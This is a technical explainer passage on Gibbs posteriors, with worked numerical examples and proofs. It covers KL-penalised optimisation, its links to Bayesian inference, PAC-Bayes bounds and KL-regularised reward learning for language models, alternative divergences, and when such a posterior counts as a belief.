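# Gibbs posteriors and their use in learning from preferences and rewards

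## What a Gibbs posterior is

A Gibbs posterior is a probability distribution over a set of candidate hypotheses. A candidate's probability depends on how plausible it was at the outset and on how badly it has performed since. Statisticians use the distribution when they can score hypotheses against data but do not trust any probability model of how the data arose. It also appears in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, and in the training of language models on human preferences. Its formula is

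q(h) = π₀(h) exp(−ηL(h)) / Z.

A hypothesis h can be any object that can be scored. The prior π₀(h) is the probability of h before scoring. The cumulative loss L(h) is the sum of the penalties that h incurs over n data points. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) lists standard penalties, including the 0–1 loss, which is one for each wrong label and zero otherwise, and the quadratic loss, which is the squared distance between a prediction and the truth. Dividing L by n gives the empirical risk, the average loss per data point. The inverse temperature η is a positive number that sets how much weight the loss has relative to the prior. The normaliser Z is the sum of π₀(h) exp(−ηL(h)) over all hypotheses, or an integral when they form a continuum. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add to one.

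Suppose three spam filters start with equal prior probabilities and make two, three and six mistakes on the same batch of emails. With η = 1, the Gibbs posterior gives them probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%. Each extra mistake divides a filter's weight by e, roughly 2.7, so a filter with three times the prior weight of another can make one more mistake and still have a slightly higher posterior probability. Halving η flattens the distribution to about 57%, 35% and 8%. Adding the same number of mistakes to all three filters leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the common factor also enters Z and cancels.

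Someone who cared only about low loss would put everything on the first filter. The Gibbs posterior is instead the distribution q that minimises

E_q[L(h)] + (1/η) KL(q ‖ π₀),

where E_q[L(h)] is the average loss of a hypothesis drawn from q. The second term is a penalty on the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) of q from the prior, which is the average, under q, of log(q(h)/π₀(h)). KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and the optimality of the exponential form follows from that fact in a few lines.

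The spam filters show the trade-off between loss and divergence. With η = 1, putting all the probability on the best filter gives a loss of 2 and a divergence of log 3, for a total of 3.10. Keeping the prior gives an average loss of 3.67 and zero divergence. The Gibbs posterior's total is 2.77, lower than that of any other distribution. This minimum equals −log Z and is called the free energy. A distribution that minimises expected loss plus a KL penalty is called "soft-optimal". It favours good hypotheses while leaving some probability on the others.

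Ordinary Bayesian inference is the special case where L(h) is minus the logarithm of the probability that h gives to the data and η = 1. Then exp(−L(h)) is the likelihood, and the formula becomes Bayes' theorem. The same loss with a different η gives a power or fractional posterior. For other losses, the posterior has several names. Knoblauch's seminar slides, *The Bayesian hangover* (2025), treat "Gibbs", "generalised" and "pseudo-posterior" as labels for one object, and *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors* (Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin, 2016) adds "PAC-Bayesian posterior" and "exponentially weighted aggregate". *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) avoids "generalised Bayes" because its results do not need the coherence condition of Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, which requires updating on two batches of data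 in turn to give the same answer as updating on both at once.

### Hypotheses, losses and rewards

In statistical learning theory, a hypothesis is usually a classification rule, such as a spam filter. Learning from preferences and rewards requires other kinds of hypotheses.

Suppose a person reads pairs of summaries and picks the better one each time, and an analyst wants to know what the person values. The analyst can let h be a reward function, which gives every possible summary a score. A reward function has a high loss if the person's picks are improbable under it, and the Gibbs posterior spreads probability over the reward functions that fit the picks reasonably well.

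In other problems h is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. For a warehouse robot, one policy might always take the shortest aisle and another might avoid aisles with people in them. The natural score is the number of parcels each policy delivers, where higher is better. Reward is loss with its sign reversed, r(h) = −L(h), so the weight becomes π₀(h) exp(ηr(h)).

The hypothesis can also be a single output. Given a request for a poem, h is one poem, π₀(h) is the probability that a language model would write it, and r(h) is the score a reader would give it. The Gibbs posterior is then a distribution over poems that resembles the model's own but gives more probability to poems readers would score highly. In this setting people usually call π₀ the reference distribution. Multiplying a distribution by the exponential of a score and renormalising is called exponential tilting. When π₀ is uniform,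 tilting reduces to the softmax function used in neural networks.

In work on rewards, the aim is usually to maximise E_q[r(h)] − β KL(q ‖ π₀), where β is the KL coefficient. The best q is proportional to π₀(h) exp(r(h)/β), and comparing the exponents shows that β = 1/η. A larger β keeps q closer to the reference π₀ and reduces the influence of the reward.

### Two kinds of feedback

Feedback is sometimes a scalar reward, a number assigned to an outcome, such as the points in a game or the share of tests that a program passes. In one experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used a classifier of product reviews to reward each text with the log-odds that the review was positive.

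People are bad at giving such numbers. Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that human judges struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, while tests on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons, in which a judge only picks the better of two outcomes, were almost as useful. Comparative judgements are still noisy. When the researchers picked the best of four texts, judging either positive sentiment or summaries of Reddit posts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries.

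The standard model of noisy comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which Ernst Zermelo had studied in the 1920s. It supposes that each option has a hidden reward and that the judge prefers a to b with probability

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))/τ)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of (r(a) − r(b))/τ. It equals one half when the two rewards are equal and approaches one as a's advantage grows. The choice noise scale τ measures how erratic the judge is. If a is better by one unit, a judge with τ = 0.5 picks it 88% of the time, one with τ = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and one with τ = 2 picks it 62% of the time. Elo ratings in chess use the same curve in different units.

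Many papers leave τ out. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) writes the model as the logistic function of r(y) − r(y′). *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) writes it as exp(r(a)) divided by exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)). The two forms are equivalent, and both set τ = 1. The omission is harmless while the units of reward are arbitrary, because doubling τ and every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. It matters once the units are fixed, or when comparing a careful judge with a careless one.

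The exponential form also shows that the Bradley–Terry model is itself a Gibbs distribution over two options, with equal prior weights and inverse temperature 1/τ. Here τ describes the judge who supplied the data. Because it acts as a temperature, it is easy to confuse with β, which an engineer chooses when using the reward afterwards.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to fine-tune a language model on human preferences. The process starts with a model that can already follow a user's questions, and uses people's judgments of answers to train a second model, the reward model, to score them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to get higher scores, typically with a KL penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty is used because a model that maximises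 the learned score alone may exploit the score's errors.

### Where the exponential form comes from

The Gibbs posterior is named after J. Willard Gibbs, whose 1902 work on statistical mechanics dealt with systems of very many particles. Nobody can track every particle, so physicists assign probabilities to the system's possible states. At a fixed temperature, a state's probability falls exponentially with its energy divided by the temperature. Replacing energy with loss gives the Gibbs posterior. η is an *inverse* temperature because a large η concentrates probability on the hypotheses with the lowest loss, just as a low temperature concentrates it on the states with the lowest energy. In 1957 E. T. Jaynes gave the formula a justification that did not depend on physics. He treated entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, as a measure of missing information about anything. Under his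 principle of maximum entropy, someone who knows only certain averages should adopt the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the averages, and that distribution has the exponential form.

Learning theorists arrived at the Gibbs posterior by asking how well a rule that did well on past data will do on new data. Zhang (2006), in *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*, studied estimators that draw a hypothesis at random from a distribution. He chose the distribution that minimises expected log-loss plus a multiple of its KL divergence from the prior. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, borrowed both mathematics and vocabulary from physics, describing sets of classification rules by Gibbs measures with a temperature and a free energy. He built on bounds that David McAllester had proved in the late 1990s. The physical interpretation is optional, and Alquier,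 Ridgway and Chopin mention it but say it is less directly useful for statistics.

The Gibbs posterior also arose in control theory, the study of how to steer a system over time. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) traces this to independent work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. In Todorov's problems, the controller incurs a KL penalty for pushing a system away from its natural behaviour, and the best policy is an exponential tilt of that behaviour. Ziebart derived the same form in 2010 for reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, which corresponds to a uniform π₀.

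According to Dymetman, language model researchers largely rediscovered these results. However, Ziegler and colleagues, who wrote down the exponential form of the optimal policy in 2019, took their KL constraint from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues, who had used it to tune sequence models. The recipe became widely known through OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the steps, which are supervised fine-tuning, then training a reward model, then reinforcement learning against that model.

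Gibbs sampling, an unrelated tool that shares the name, is an algorithm for drawing random samples from a distribution over many variables. It redraws one variable at a time, each from its conditional distribution given the current values of the others. It works on many distributions that don't involve losses, and a Gibbs posterior exists whether or not anyone samples from it. The two can be used together, since Gibbs sampling is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, and Alquier and colleagues report that such methods are usually recommended for computing with Gibbs posteriors. They also found these methods too slow for many large datasets and proposed approximating the posterior with a simpler distribution, such as a Gaussian. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) uses the similar term "Gibbs algorithm" for the rule that maps a dataset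 to its Gibbs posterior.

### What papers call η, β and τ

Notation and terminology vary because several fields found the formula separately. Many statisticians call η the learning rate, as *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) does. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses the same name but writes it ω. Engineers who train neural networks use "learning rate" for the size of each step the training algorithm takes. The rate of 1.77 × 10⁻⁵ that Ziegler and colleagues report for their reward model is a step size, not a value of η.

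The worst notation clashes involve β and τ. IPO, a method for training directly on comparisons, maximises the probability that the model's output beats a rival output, minus a KL penalty. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) writes the weight on that penalty as τ, *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* writes it as β, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes it as 1/β. Raising β therefore pulls the model towards its reference under the second convention but lets it move further away under the third.

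The meaning of λ also varies between papers. In Alquier's tutorial λ multiplies the average loss, and in Zhang's paper it multiplies the KL divergence, so a larger λ gives the data more weight in the first and less in the second.

| Letter | Where | What it does there | Same quantity in the symbols defined above |
|---|---|---|---|
| η | *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* | "learning rate" on the loss | η |
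| λ | Alquier | multiplies the average loss | ηn |
| λ | Zhang | multiplies the KL divergence | 1/η |
| β | Catoni | inverse temperature on the average error | ηn |
| β | Ziegler and colleagues | multiplies the KL divergence | β = 1/η |
| β | *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* | inverse temperature; the KL weight is 1/β | η = 1/β |
| τ | *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* | multiplies the KL divergence | β, and not the judge's noise scale τ |

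## Why a penalty on divergence from the prior gives exponential weights

The Gibbs posterior minimises expected loss plus a KL penalty. For any distribution q over the hypotheses, call that total

J(q) = E_q[L(h)] + (1/η) KL(q ‖ π₀).

Nothing restricts the form of q in advance, yet the minimiser always has exponential weights.

Suppose we move a tiny amount of probability from hypothesis h to h′. Per unit of probability moved, the expected loss changes by L(h′) − L(h), and the KL divergence changes by log(q(h′)/π₀(h′)) − log(q(h)/π₀(h)). If q is optimal, no such move can lower J, so L(h) + (1/η) log(q(h)/π₀(h)) must have the same value for every hypothesis. Solving for q(h) means inverting the logarithm that came from the KL divergence, which gives π₀(h) exp(−ηL(h)) times a constant.

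### A proof without calculus

The thought experiment finds a candidate but does not rule out a better distribution somewhere else. A direct calculation does, and both Alquier's tutorial and Alquier and colleagues rely on it. Write q* for the Gibbs posterior, so that q*(h) = π₀(h) exp(−ηL(h)) / Z. Taking logarithms and comparing q* with an arbitrary distribution q gives, for each hypothesis,

log(q(h)/q*(h)) = log(q(h)/π₀(h)) + ηL(h) + log Z.

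Averaging both sides under q turns the two log-ratios into KL divergences:

KL(q ‖ q*) = KL(q ‖ π₀) + η E_q[L(h)] + log Z.

Dividing by η and rearranging gives

J(q) = (1/η) KL(q ‖ q*) − (1/η) log Z.

The last term does not depend on q, so minimising J means minimising KL(q ‖ q*), which is zero when q = q* and positive otherwise. Therefore q* is the unique minimiser, and the minimum of J is −(1/η) log Z.

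The proof relies on KL divergence being non-negative, which follows from the inequality log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. If we set x = q*(h)/q(h) and average both sides under q, the left side becomes −KL(q ‖ q*). The right side becomes the total probability under q* of the hypotheses with q(h) > 0, minus one, which is at most zero.

With rewards, the signs flip, and the objective E_q[r(h)] − β KL(q ‖ π₀) equals β log Z − β KL(q ‖ q*), where Z is now the average of exp(r(h)/β) under the reference distribution π₀.

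### An example with three hypotheses

Suppose the prior gives hypotheses A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their losses turn out to be 3, 1 and 0. The prior and the data disagree, since the favourite did worst. With η = 1 the unnormalised weights are

- A: 0.5 × e⁻³ = 0.025
- B: 0.3 × e⁻¹ = 0.110
- C: 0.2 × e⁰ = 0.200

The unnormalized weights sum to Z = 0.335, and dividing them by Z gives posterior probabilities of 0.074, 0.329 and 0.597. The expected loss is 3 × 0.074 + 0.329 = 0.552, and the divergence from the prior is 0.541. Their sum is 1.093, which equals −log 0.335, matching the identity.

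| Distribution | A, B, C | Expected loss | KL from prior | Total J | KL(q ‖ q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.800 | 0 | 1.800 | 0.707 |
| All on C | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1.609 | 1.609 | 0.517 |
| B and C equally | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 1.214 | 0.121 |
| Gibbs posterior | 0.074, 0.329, 0.597 | 0.552 | 0.541 | 1.093 | 0 |

Putting all the probability on C gives a divergence of log(1/0.2) = 1.609, because the KL divergence of a point mass from the prior is the log of one over its prior probability. This divergence outweighs the benefit of zero loss. The even split between B and C has a slightly lower expected loss than the Gibbs posterior but is further from the prior, partly because it gives A no probability. In each row the total exceeds 1.093 by exactly the figure in the last column.

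The KL penalty also breaks ties between distributions with equal expected reward. Suppose a program earns a reward of 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Every distribution over passing programs then maximises expected reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that adding the KL penalty leaves a single maximiser. It keeps the passing programs in the same proportions as the reference distribution and divides the probability of each failing program, relative to the passing ones, by exp(1/β).

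### The cost of using a different distribution

The identity shows that q* is the minimizer and that using any other q raises the objective by exactly (1/η) KL(q ‖ q*). A proof by calculus would have found only the minimizer. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) derives the same result for rewards, where this gap is the regret, the shortfall from the best attainable value of the objective.

This matters because people can seldom use q* itself. For a neural network's parameters or a language model's possible outputs, the sum in Z has an enormous number of terms. Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization*, describe the computation as #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a problem whose individual solutions are easy to check. People usually search a manageable family of distributions instead,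 such as Gaussians or the policies that a given network can represent. By the identity, the member of the family with the lowest J also has the smallest KL(q ‖ q*). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* proves this for any restricted class, so maximising reward with a KL penalty amounts to fitting a target distribution.

J(q) does not contain Z, so an algorithm can bring q closer to q* by lowering J step by step, without computing q* itself. But without Z, it cannot determine how far J is above its minimum. In the example, a total of 1.214 could be the minimum or 0.121 above it.

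The order of the arguments in KL(q ‖ q*) affects which distribution a restricted search finds. A q that puts all its probability on C leaves out hypotheses that hold 40% of the Gibbs posterior's probability, yet the divergence is only 0.517. KL(q* ‖ q) would be infinite, because q gives zero probability to hypotheses that have positive probability under q*. Minimizing KL(q ‖ q*) over a family too simple to match the whole target can therefore give a q that covers only part of it, with a modest divergence.

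### The duality and the evidence lower bound

The identity has several names. Written for an arbitrary score g in place of −ηL, it gives

log E_π₀[exp(g(h))] = max over q of { E_q[g(h)] − KL(q ‖ π₀) }.

Probabilists call this the Donsker–Varadhan formula, and physicists and information theorists call it the Gibbs variational principle. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (Singh, Wongso and colleagues, 2025) traces the finite case to an exercise in Solomon Kullback's 1959 textbook and the general case to Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan in 1976. Arnold Zellner rediscovered it in statistics in 1988.

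The formula is a duality because it links a function of scores, on the left, to a function of distributions, the KL divergence on the right, and each determines the other. Alquier uses the formula to prove guarantees about new data. He takes g to be a multiple of the gap between a hypothesis's true error rate and its error rate on the sample. The left-hand side involves only the prior, which the analyst fixes before seeing the data, so standard probability inequalities can bound it. The formula then bounds the average gap for every q at once, including one the analyst chose after seeing the data.

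In Bayesian statistics the same identity yields the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Let L(h) be minus the log-likelihood and set η = 1. Then Z is the probability of the data averaged over the prior, which statisticians call the evidence, and −J(q) is the ELBO. As Singh and colleagues write it,

log Z = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ q*).

The ELBO never exceeds the log-evidence, and the gap between them is the error of the approximation. If the three losses in the example were negative log-likelihoods, the log-evidence would be −1.093, while the ELBO would be −1.800 at the prior and −1.214 at the even split between B and C. Variational autoencoders and many Bayesian neural networks train by raising the ELBO, so they solve the same problem as a KL-penalised reward maximiser, with the log-likelihood as the reward.

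### One identity for a whole family

The Gibbs posteriors for different values of η form a family, which starts at the prior when η = 0. Dymetman derives the variational identity from a more general one that compares any distribution q with two members of the family. Writing q₁ and q₂ for the Gibbs posteriors at η₁ and η₂, with normalisers Z₁ and Z₂, the identity is

KL(q ‖ q₂) − KL(q ‖ q₁) = log Z₂ − log Z₁ + (η₂ − η₁) E_q[L(h)].

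This follows because the log-ratio of q₁ to q₂ is a constant plus a multiple of the loss, so its average under q depends on q only through the expected loss. Setting η₁ = 0 makes q₁ the prior and Z₁ equal to one, which recovers the earlier identity.

Another substitution compares q and q* by their distances from the prior:

KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ q*) + KL(q* ‖ π₀) + η (E_q*[L(h)] − E_q[L(h)]).

When q and q* have the same expected loss, the last term disappears and the divergences add like the squared sides of a right-angled triangle, so Dymetman calls the result a Pythagorean theorem. Information geometers had long known versions of it, usually proved with more advanced mathematics. Dymetman's proof needs only substitution and the fact that KL divergence is non-negative, and it allows q to be any distribution with a finite expected loss, whether or not it belongs to the family.

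### A budget instead of a penalty

Engineers sometimes prefer to limit the divergence from the prior directly. They then minimize expected loss over distributions q with KL(q ‖ π₀) ≤ ε. The solution is again a Gibbs posterior, with η set so that KL(q ‖ π₀) = ε.

The identity also proves this. Suppose q* has a divergence of exactly ε, and let q be any distribution with a divergence of at most ε. J(q) is at least J(q*), and q's KL term is no larger than that of q*, so q's expected loss must be at least as high as that of q*. In the example, a divergence limit of 0.541 gives the Gibbs posterior with η = 1, and no distribution within that limit has an expected loss below 0.552.

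Here 1/η is a Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the lowest achievable expected loss falls as the budget grows. At η = 1, raising the budget from 0.541 to 0.551 lowers that loss by about 0.01. At a larger η, the same increase would lower it by less. Once the budget reaches 1.609, all the probability can go on C, so the loss can fall no further and no finite η corresponds to the solution.

*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves the reward version, in which a policy maximises expected reward within a KL budget. Daunas and colleagues prove that penalised and budgeted problems share a solution for a wide class of divergences, and they identify an exception when every hypothesis has the same loss. Any distribution within the budget then solves the budgeted problem, but only the prior solves the penalised one.

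Because the two forms are equivalent, practitioners can switch between them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, note that people who fine-tune language models often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. This in effect sets a budget and leaves the algorithm to find the multiplier β.

The reverse of the budget problem is to fix the expected loss and find the distribution that diverges least from the prior. By Dymetman's Pythagorean theorem, any distribution q with the same expected loss as q* has a divergence from the prior of KL(q* ‖ π₀) + KL(q ‖ q*). The second term is never negative, so q* is the closest. In the example, the distribution that gives A a probability of 0, B 0.552 and C 0.448 also has an expected loss of 0.552, but its divergence from the prior is 0.698, compared with 0.541 for the Gibbs posterior. With a uniform prior,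 minimizing the divergence at a fixed expected loss is Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy.

### When there is no solution

The proof divides by Z, so Z must be positive and finite. This holds for nonnegative losses as long as the prior gives some probability to hypotheses with finite loss. Each factor exp(−ηL(h)) then lies between zero and one, and so does Z. The requirement is also met when rewards have an upper limit, or when there are finitely many hypotheses, all with finite rewards.

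Unbounded rewards can make Z infinite. Suppose that, for outputs drawn from the reference distribution, the chance that the reward exceeds t is e⁻ᵗ. Averaging exp(r/β) over these outputs gives Z = β/(β − 1) when β is greater than one. At β = 2, Z is 2 and the average reward is 2 under the tilted distribution, compared with 1 under the reference distribution. At β = 1 or below, the exponential weight grows at least as fast as the probabilities shrink, so Z is infinite. The penalised objective then has no upper limit, so no q maximises it.

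No solution exists for any β when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average reward can then be made as high as desired while the KL divergence from the prior stays below any chosen positive amount. Their construction moves a little probability onto very rare outcomes with very high reward. Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² for t above one, which makes the average reward 2. Raising the probability of a reward above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred lifts the average to about 22, with a KL divergence of 0.082. Raising the probability of a reward above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 gives the same average with a KL divergence of 0.00015. Capping the KL divergence doesn't help either, because even a tiny cap allows an unlimited average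 reward.

A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible outputs, so its rewards are bounded and an optimum exists. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but they treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over the range it covers. The theorem still guarantees a maximiser for such a reward, but that maximiser may depend almost entirely on a few extreme outputs.

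The prior also limits which hypotheses the posterior can support. If π₀(h) = 0, any q that gives h positive probability has infinite KL divergence from π₀, so the Gibbs posterior gives h zero probability, however low its loss. Daunas and colleagues describe this as a bias that no amount of data can overcome, and they stress its importance for choosing the prior. A hypothesis with positive prior probability and finite loss always has positive posterior probability.

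For language models the exclusion is rarely absolute, because they give almost every string of text some probability, but a very small probability can have much the same effect. If one output is a trillion times less probable than another under the reference distribution, its reward must be higher by about 27.6β for the two to be equally probable under the Gibbs posterior.

### Other penalties give other weights

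The exponential weights come from choosing KL as the penalty. KL is one of the f-divergences, which average f(q(h)/π₀(h)) under the prior, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. KL uses f(x) = x log x, and the chi-squared divergence uses f(x) = x² − 1.

The thought experiment about moving probability works for any smooth f. At the optimum, L(h) + (1/η) f′(q(h)/π₀(h)) must be the same for every hypothesis with positive probability. For KL, f′ is a logarithm plus a constant, so its inverse is an exponential. For chi-squared, f′(x) = 2x, so the ratio of posterior to prior falls linearly as the loss rises. The ratio equals 1 + (η/2)(L̄ − L(h)), where L̄ is the average loss under the prior, provided this is not negative for any hypothesis. In the example, L̄ is 1.8, so with η = 1 the ratios for A, B and C are 0.4, 1.4 and 1.9.

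| Penalty | How the ratio to the prior depends on loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(q ‖ π₀) | exponential | 0.074 | 0.329 | 0.597 |
| Chi-squared | straight line, cut off at zero | 0.200 | 0.420 | 0.380 |
| KL(π₀ ‖ q) | one over (loss plus a constant) | 0.151 | 0.227 | 0.622 |

These penalties have different scales, so the differences in overall concentration mean little, but no change of scale would remove the differences in shape. With chi-squared and η = 2, the straight line reaches zero before A, so the solution gives A zero probability, B 0.48 and C 0.52. The main theorem of Daunas and colleagues excludes such cases because it requires every ratio to be positive. A formula in Alquier's *Non-Exponentially Weighted Aggregation* (2020) covers them by replacing the line's negative values with zero.

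Under exponential weights, unlike the straight line, the odds between two hypotheses depend only on their own priors and losses. With η = 1, the Gibbs posterior odds of C over B are 1.81 to 1 whether or not A is among the candidates. Under the chi-squared penalty, removing A, a poor hypothesis, reverses the order of the other two. B leads C by 0.42 to 0.38 when A is included, but C leads B by 0.52 to 0.48 when A is removed and the prior is rescaled to 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C.

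Conversely, Sklaviadis, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *The Bayesian Learning Rule Beyond KL Geometry* that KL is the only penalty for which the bound −log Z is always exact. To see why, let η = 1 and suppose that for some penalty D, the Gibbs posterior brings the expected loss plus D to exactly −log Z for every loss. For any q that is positive wherever the prior is, define the loss L(h) = −log(q(h)/π₀(h)). Then Z = 1 and the Gibbs posterior is q itself, so E_q[L(h)] + D(q) = 0. Therefore D(q) = E_q[log(q(h)/π₀(h))], which is the KL divergence. KL is also the only f-divergence that satisfies the coherence condition of Bissiri, Holmes and Walker.

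KL is not the best penalty for every purpose. Alquier (2020) studies a learner that picks a hypothesis at random in each round, then sees the losses, and aims for a total loss not much higher than that of the best single hypothesis in hindsight. His guarantee for exponential weights requires bounded losses. The guarantee for the chi-squared penalty requires only a bound on the average squared loss under the prior, so it allows unbounded losses, but it penalizes hypotheses with low prior probability far more. For a hypothesis with prior probability 1/1,000, the penalty in the guarantee is proportional to log 1,000, or about 6.9, under KL and to 999 under chi-squared.

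Daunas and colleagues compared several penalties in a numerical example and got better results from the Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger divergences than from KL in either direction. They also proved that two different penalties can produce the same distribution if the loss is suitably transformed. An analyst who finds exponential weights too severe on large losses can therefore change either the penalty or the loss.

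## When the result is a belief and when it is a decision rule

A KL penalty leads to exponential weights, but this doesn't explain why one should choose KL. When the loss is a negative log-likelihood, Bayes' theorem gives an independent reason to use these weights, and a posterior probability of 72% is a degree of belief that someone could bet on. With any other loss, the weights need a different justification, and the 72% may not be a degree of belief.

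### Updating in two batches

The best-known justification is in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2013). They consider a statistician who wants to learn one feature of a population, such as its median, without modelling the rest of it. The median is the value of θ that minimises the average loss |θ − x| over the population, so this loss connects the data to the median without a model of how the data arose. Bissiri and colleagues argue that the statistician's beliefs about θ must change somehow when data arrive, and that the new beliefs can depend only on the old ones and the loss on the data.

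"A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions" treats reporting a distribution as a decision. The best report minimises the expected loss on the data plus some divergence from the prior. The paper also requires coherence, meaning that updating on two batches of data in turn must give the same distribution as updating on both at once. It assumes that losses are additive, so the loss on the combined data is the sum of the losses on the batches.

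Exponential weights are coherent because exp(−ηL₁) times exp(−ηL₂) is exp(−η(L₁ + L₂)). The chi-squared penalty is not. Take hypotheses A, B and C from the earlier example, with prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and suppose their losses of 3, 1 and 0 arrive as a morning batch of 2, 1 and 0 and an evening batch of 1, 0 and 0. With η = 1, the probabilities of A, B and C are

| Order of updating | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
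|---|---|---|
| Both batches at once | 0.074, 0.329, 0.597 | 0.200, 0.420, 0.380 |
| Morning, then evening | 0.074, 0.329, 0.597 | 0.215, 0.401, 0.384 |
| Evening, then morning | 0.074, 0.329, 0.597 | 0.211, 0.398, 0.391 |

Among smooth f-divergences, only KL gives coherent updates. At the optimum, ηL(h) + f′(ρ(h)) is the same for every hypothesis h, where ρ(h) is the ratio of the new probability to the old. Two updates in a row add the losses and multiply the ratios, so coherence requires f′(ρ₁ρ₂) to equal f′(ρ₁) + f′(ρ₂), up to a constant. Only a logarithmic f′ satisfies this, and the penalty is then a multiple of KL.

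Nicholls, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference*, spell out the theorem's assumptions. The penalty must be an f-divergence, the minimum must be unique, and coherence must hold for every prior, loss and dataset. They also extend the result to losses that depend on the statistician's current beliefs. Such losses arise when a statistician joins two models but stops the unreliable one's data from influencing the other. Nicholls and colleagues admit that their version has "a circular feeling", because they define additivity using the update they want to justify.

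Coherence determines the form of the penalty but not its weight. Every value of η passes the two-batch test, including 1 and 0.5, which gave the best spam filter probabilities of 72% and 57%. Bissiri and colleagues acknowledge that the scale of the loss is free and suggest several ways to set it. In one example, they grouped sixteen southern US states by their Republican vote between 1900 and 1968. Two settings of the same calibration method gave η = 0.0036 and η = 0.0012, and they used the smaller. Tripling η cubes the odds between two groupings with equal prior weight, so 10 to 1 becomes 1,000 to 1. Their posterior left considerable doubt about whether Virginia and North Carolina belong together, but the amount of doubt depends on η, so anyone betting on the question would first need to know which value to use.

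### A test for belief

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, reject the claim that such an update is always a belief. They call a distribution a belief posterior if it follows by conditioning from a joint probability model of hypotheses and data. A decision posterior is a randomised rule for picking a hypothesis, which someone adopts because it does well on a loss. Their theorem states that a Gibbs posterior is a belief posterior exactly when the loss of hypothesis h on data x has the form

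L(h; x) = −(1/η) log p_h(x) + c(x),

where p_h(x) is the probability that h gives to x, and c(x) is the same for every hypothesis. The proof takes one step. If the Gibbs and Bayesian posteriors agree on some data x, then exp(−ηL(h; x)) and p_h(x) must be proportional across hypotheses, and taking logarithms gives the formula.

Dividing exp(−ηL(h; x)) by its sum over all possible data, A(h), turns it into a likelihood, but if A(h) differs between hypotheses, this changes their relative weights and so produces a different posterior. McAlinn and Takanashi's normalisation test checks whether A(h) is finite and the same for every h. As they state it, the test is slightly too strict, because it can reject a genuine log-likelihood with an added term that depends only on the data. The exact condition is that some positive weighting of the data, common to all hypotheses, makes the weighted sums equal.

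The spam filters pass the test because each email has two possible labels and a filter is right about exactly one of them, so the sum over labels is 1 + e^(−η) for every filter. With η = 1, the Gibbs posterior is Bayes' theorem under a model in which every filter mislabels each email independently with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. The absolute error |θ − x| also passes, and corresponds to a model in which the data have a double-exponential distribution centred on θ. Passing the test shows that a suitable model exists, but not that anyone believes it. For example, if the filters made two, three and six mistakes on a thousand emails, nobody would think that they err 27% of the time.

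McAlinn and Takanashi's example of failure concerns the spread σ of measurements y₁, …, yₙ around zero. The loss is Σyᵢ²/(2σ²), which is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood without its n log σ term. For any nonzero data, a larger σ lowers this loss and so raises exp(−ηL). The sum of exp(−ηL) over possible data therefore also rises with σ, however the data are weighted. Suppose the measurements are 1, −1, 2 and −2, and the candidates for σ are 1, 2 and 10, with equal prior probabilities. With η = 1, the Gibbs posterior gives σ = 10 a probability of 76%. Under the Gaussian model, which includes the n log σ term, that probability is 0.4% and σ = 2 is the most probable value.

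### Why a decision maker would randomise

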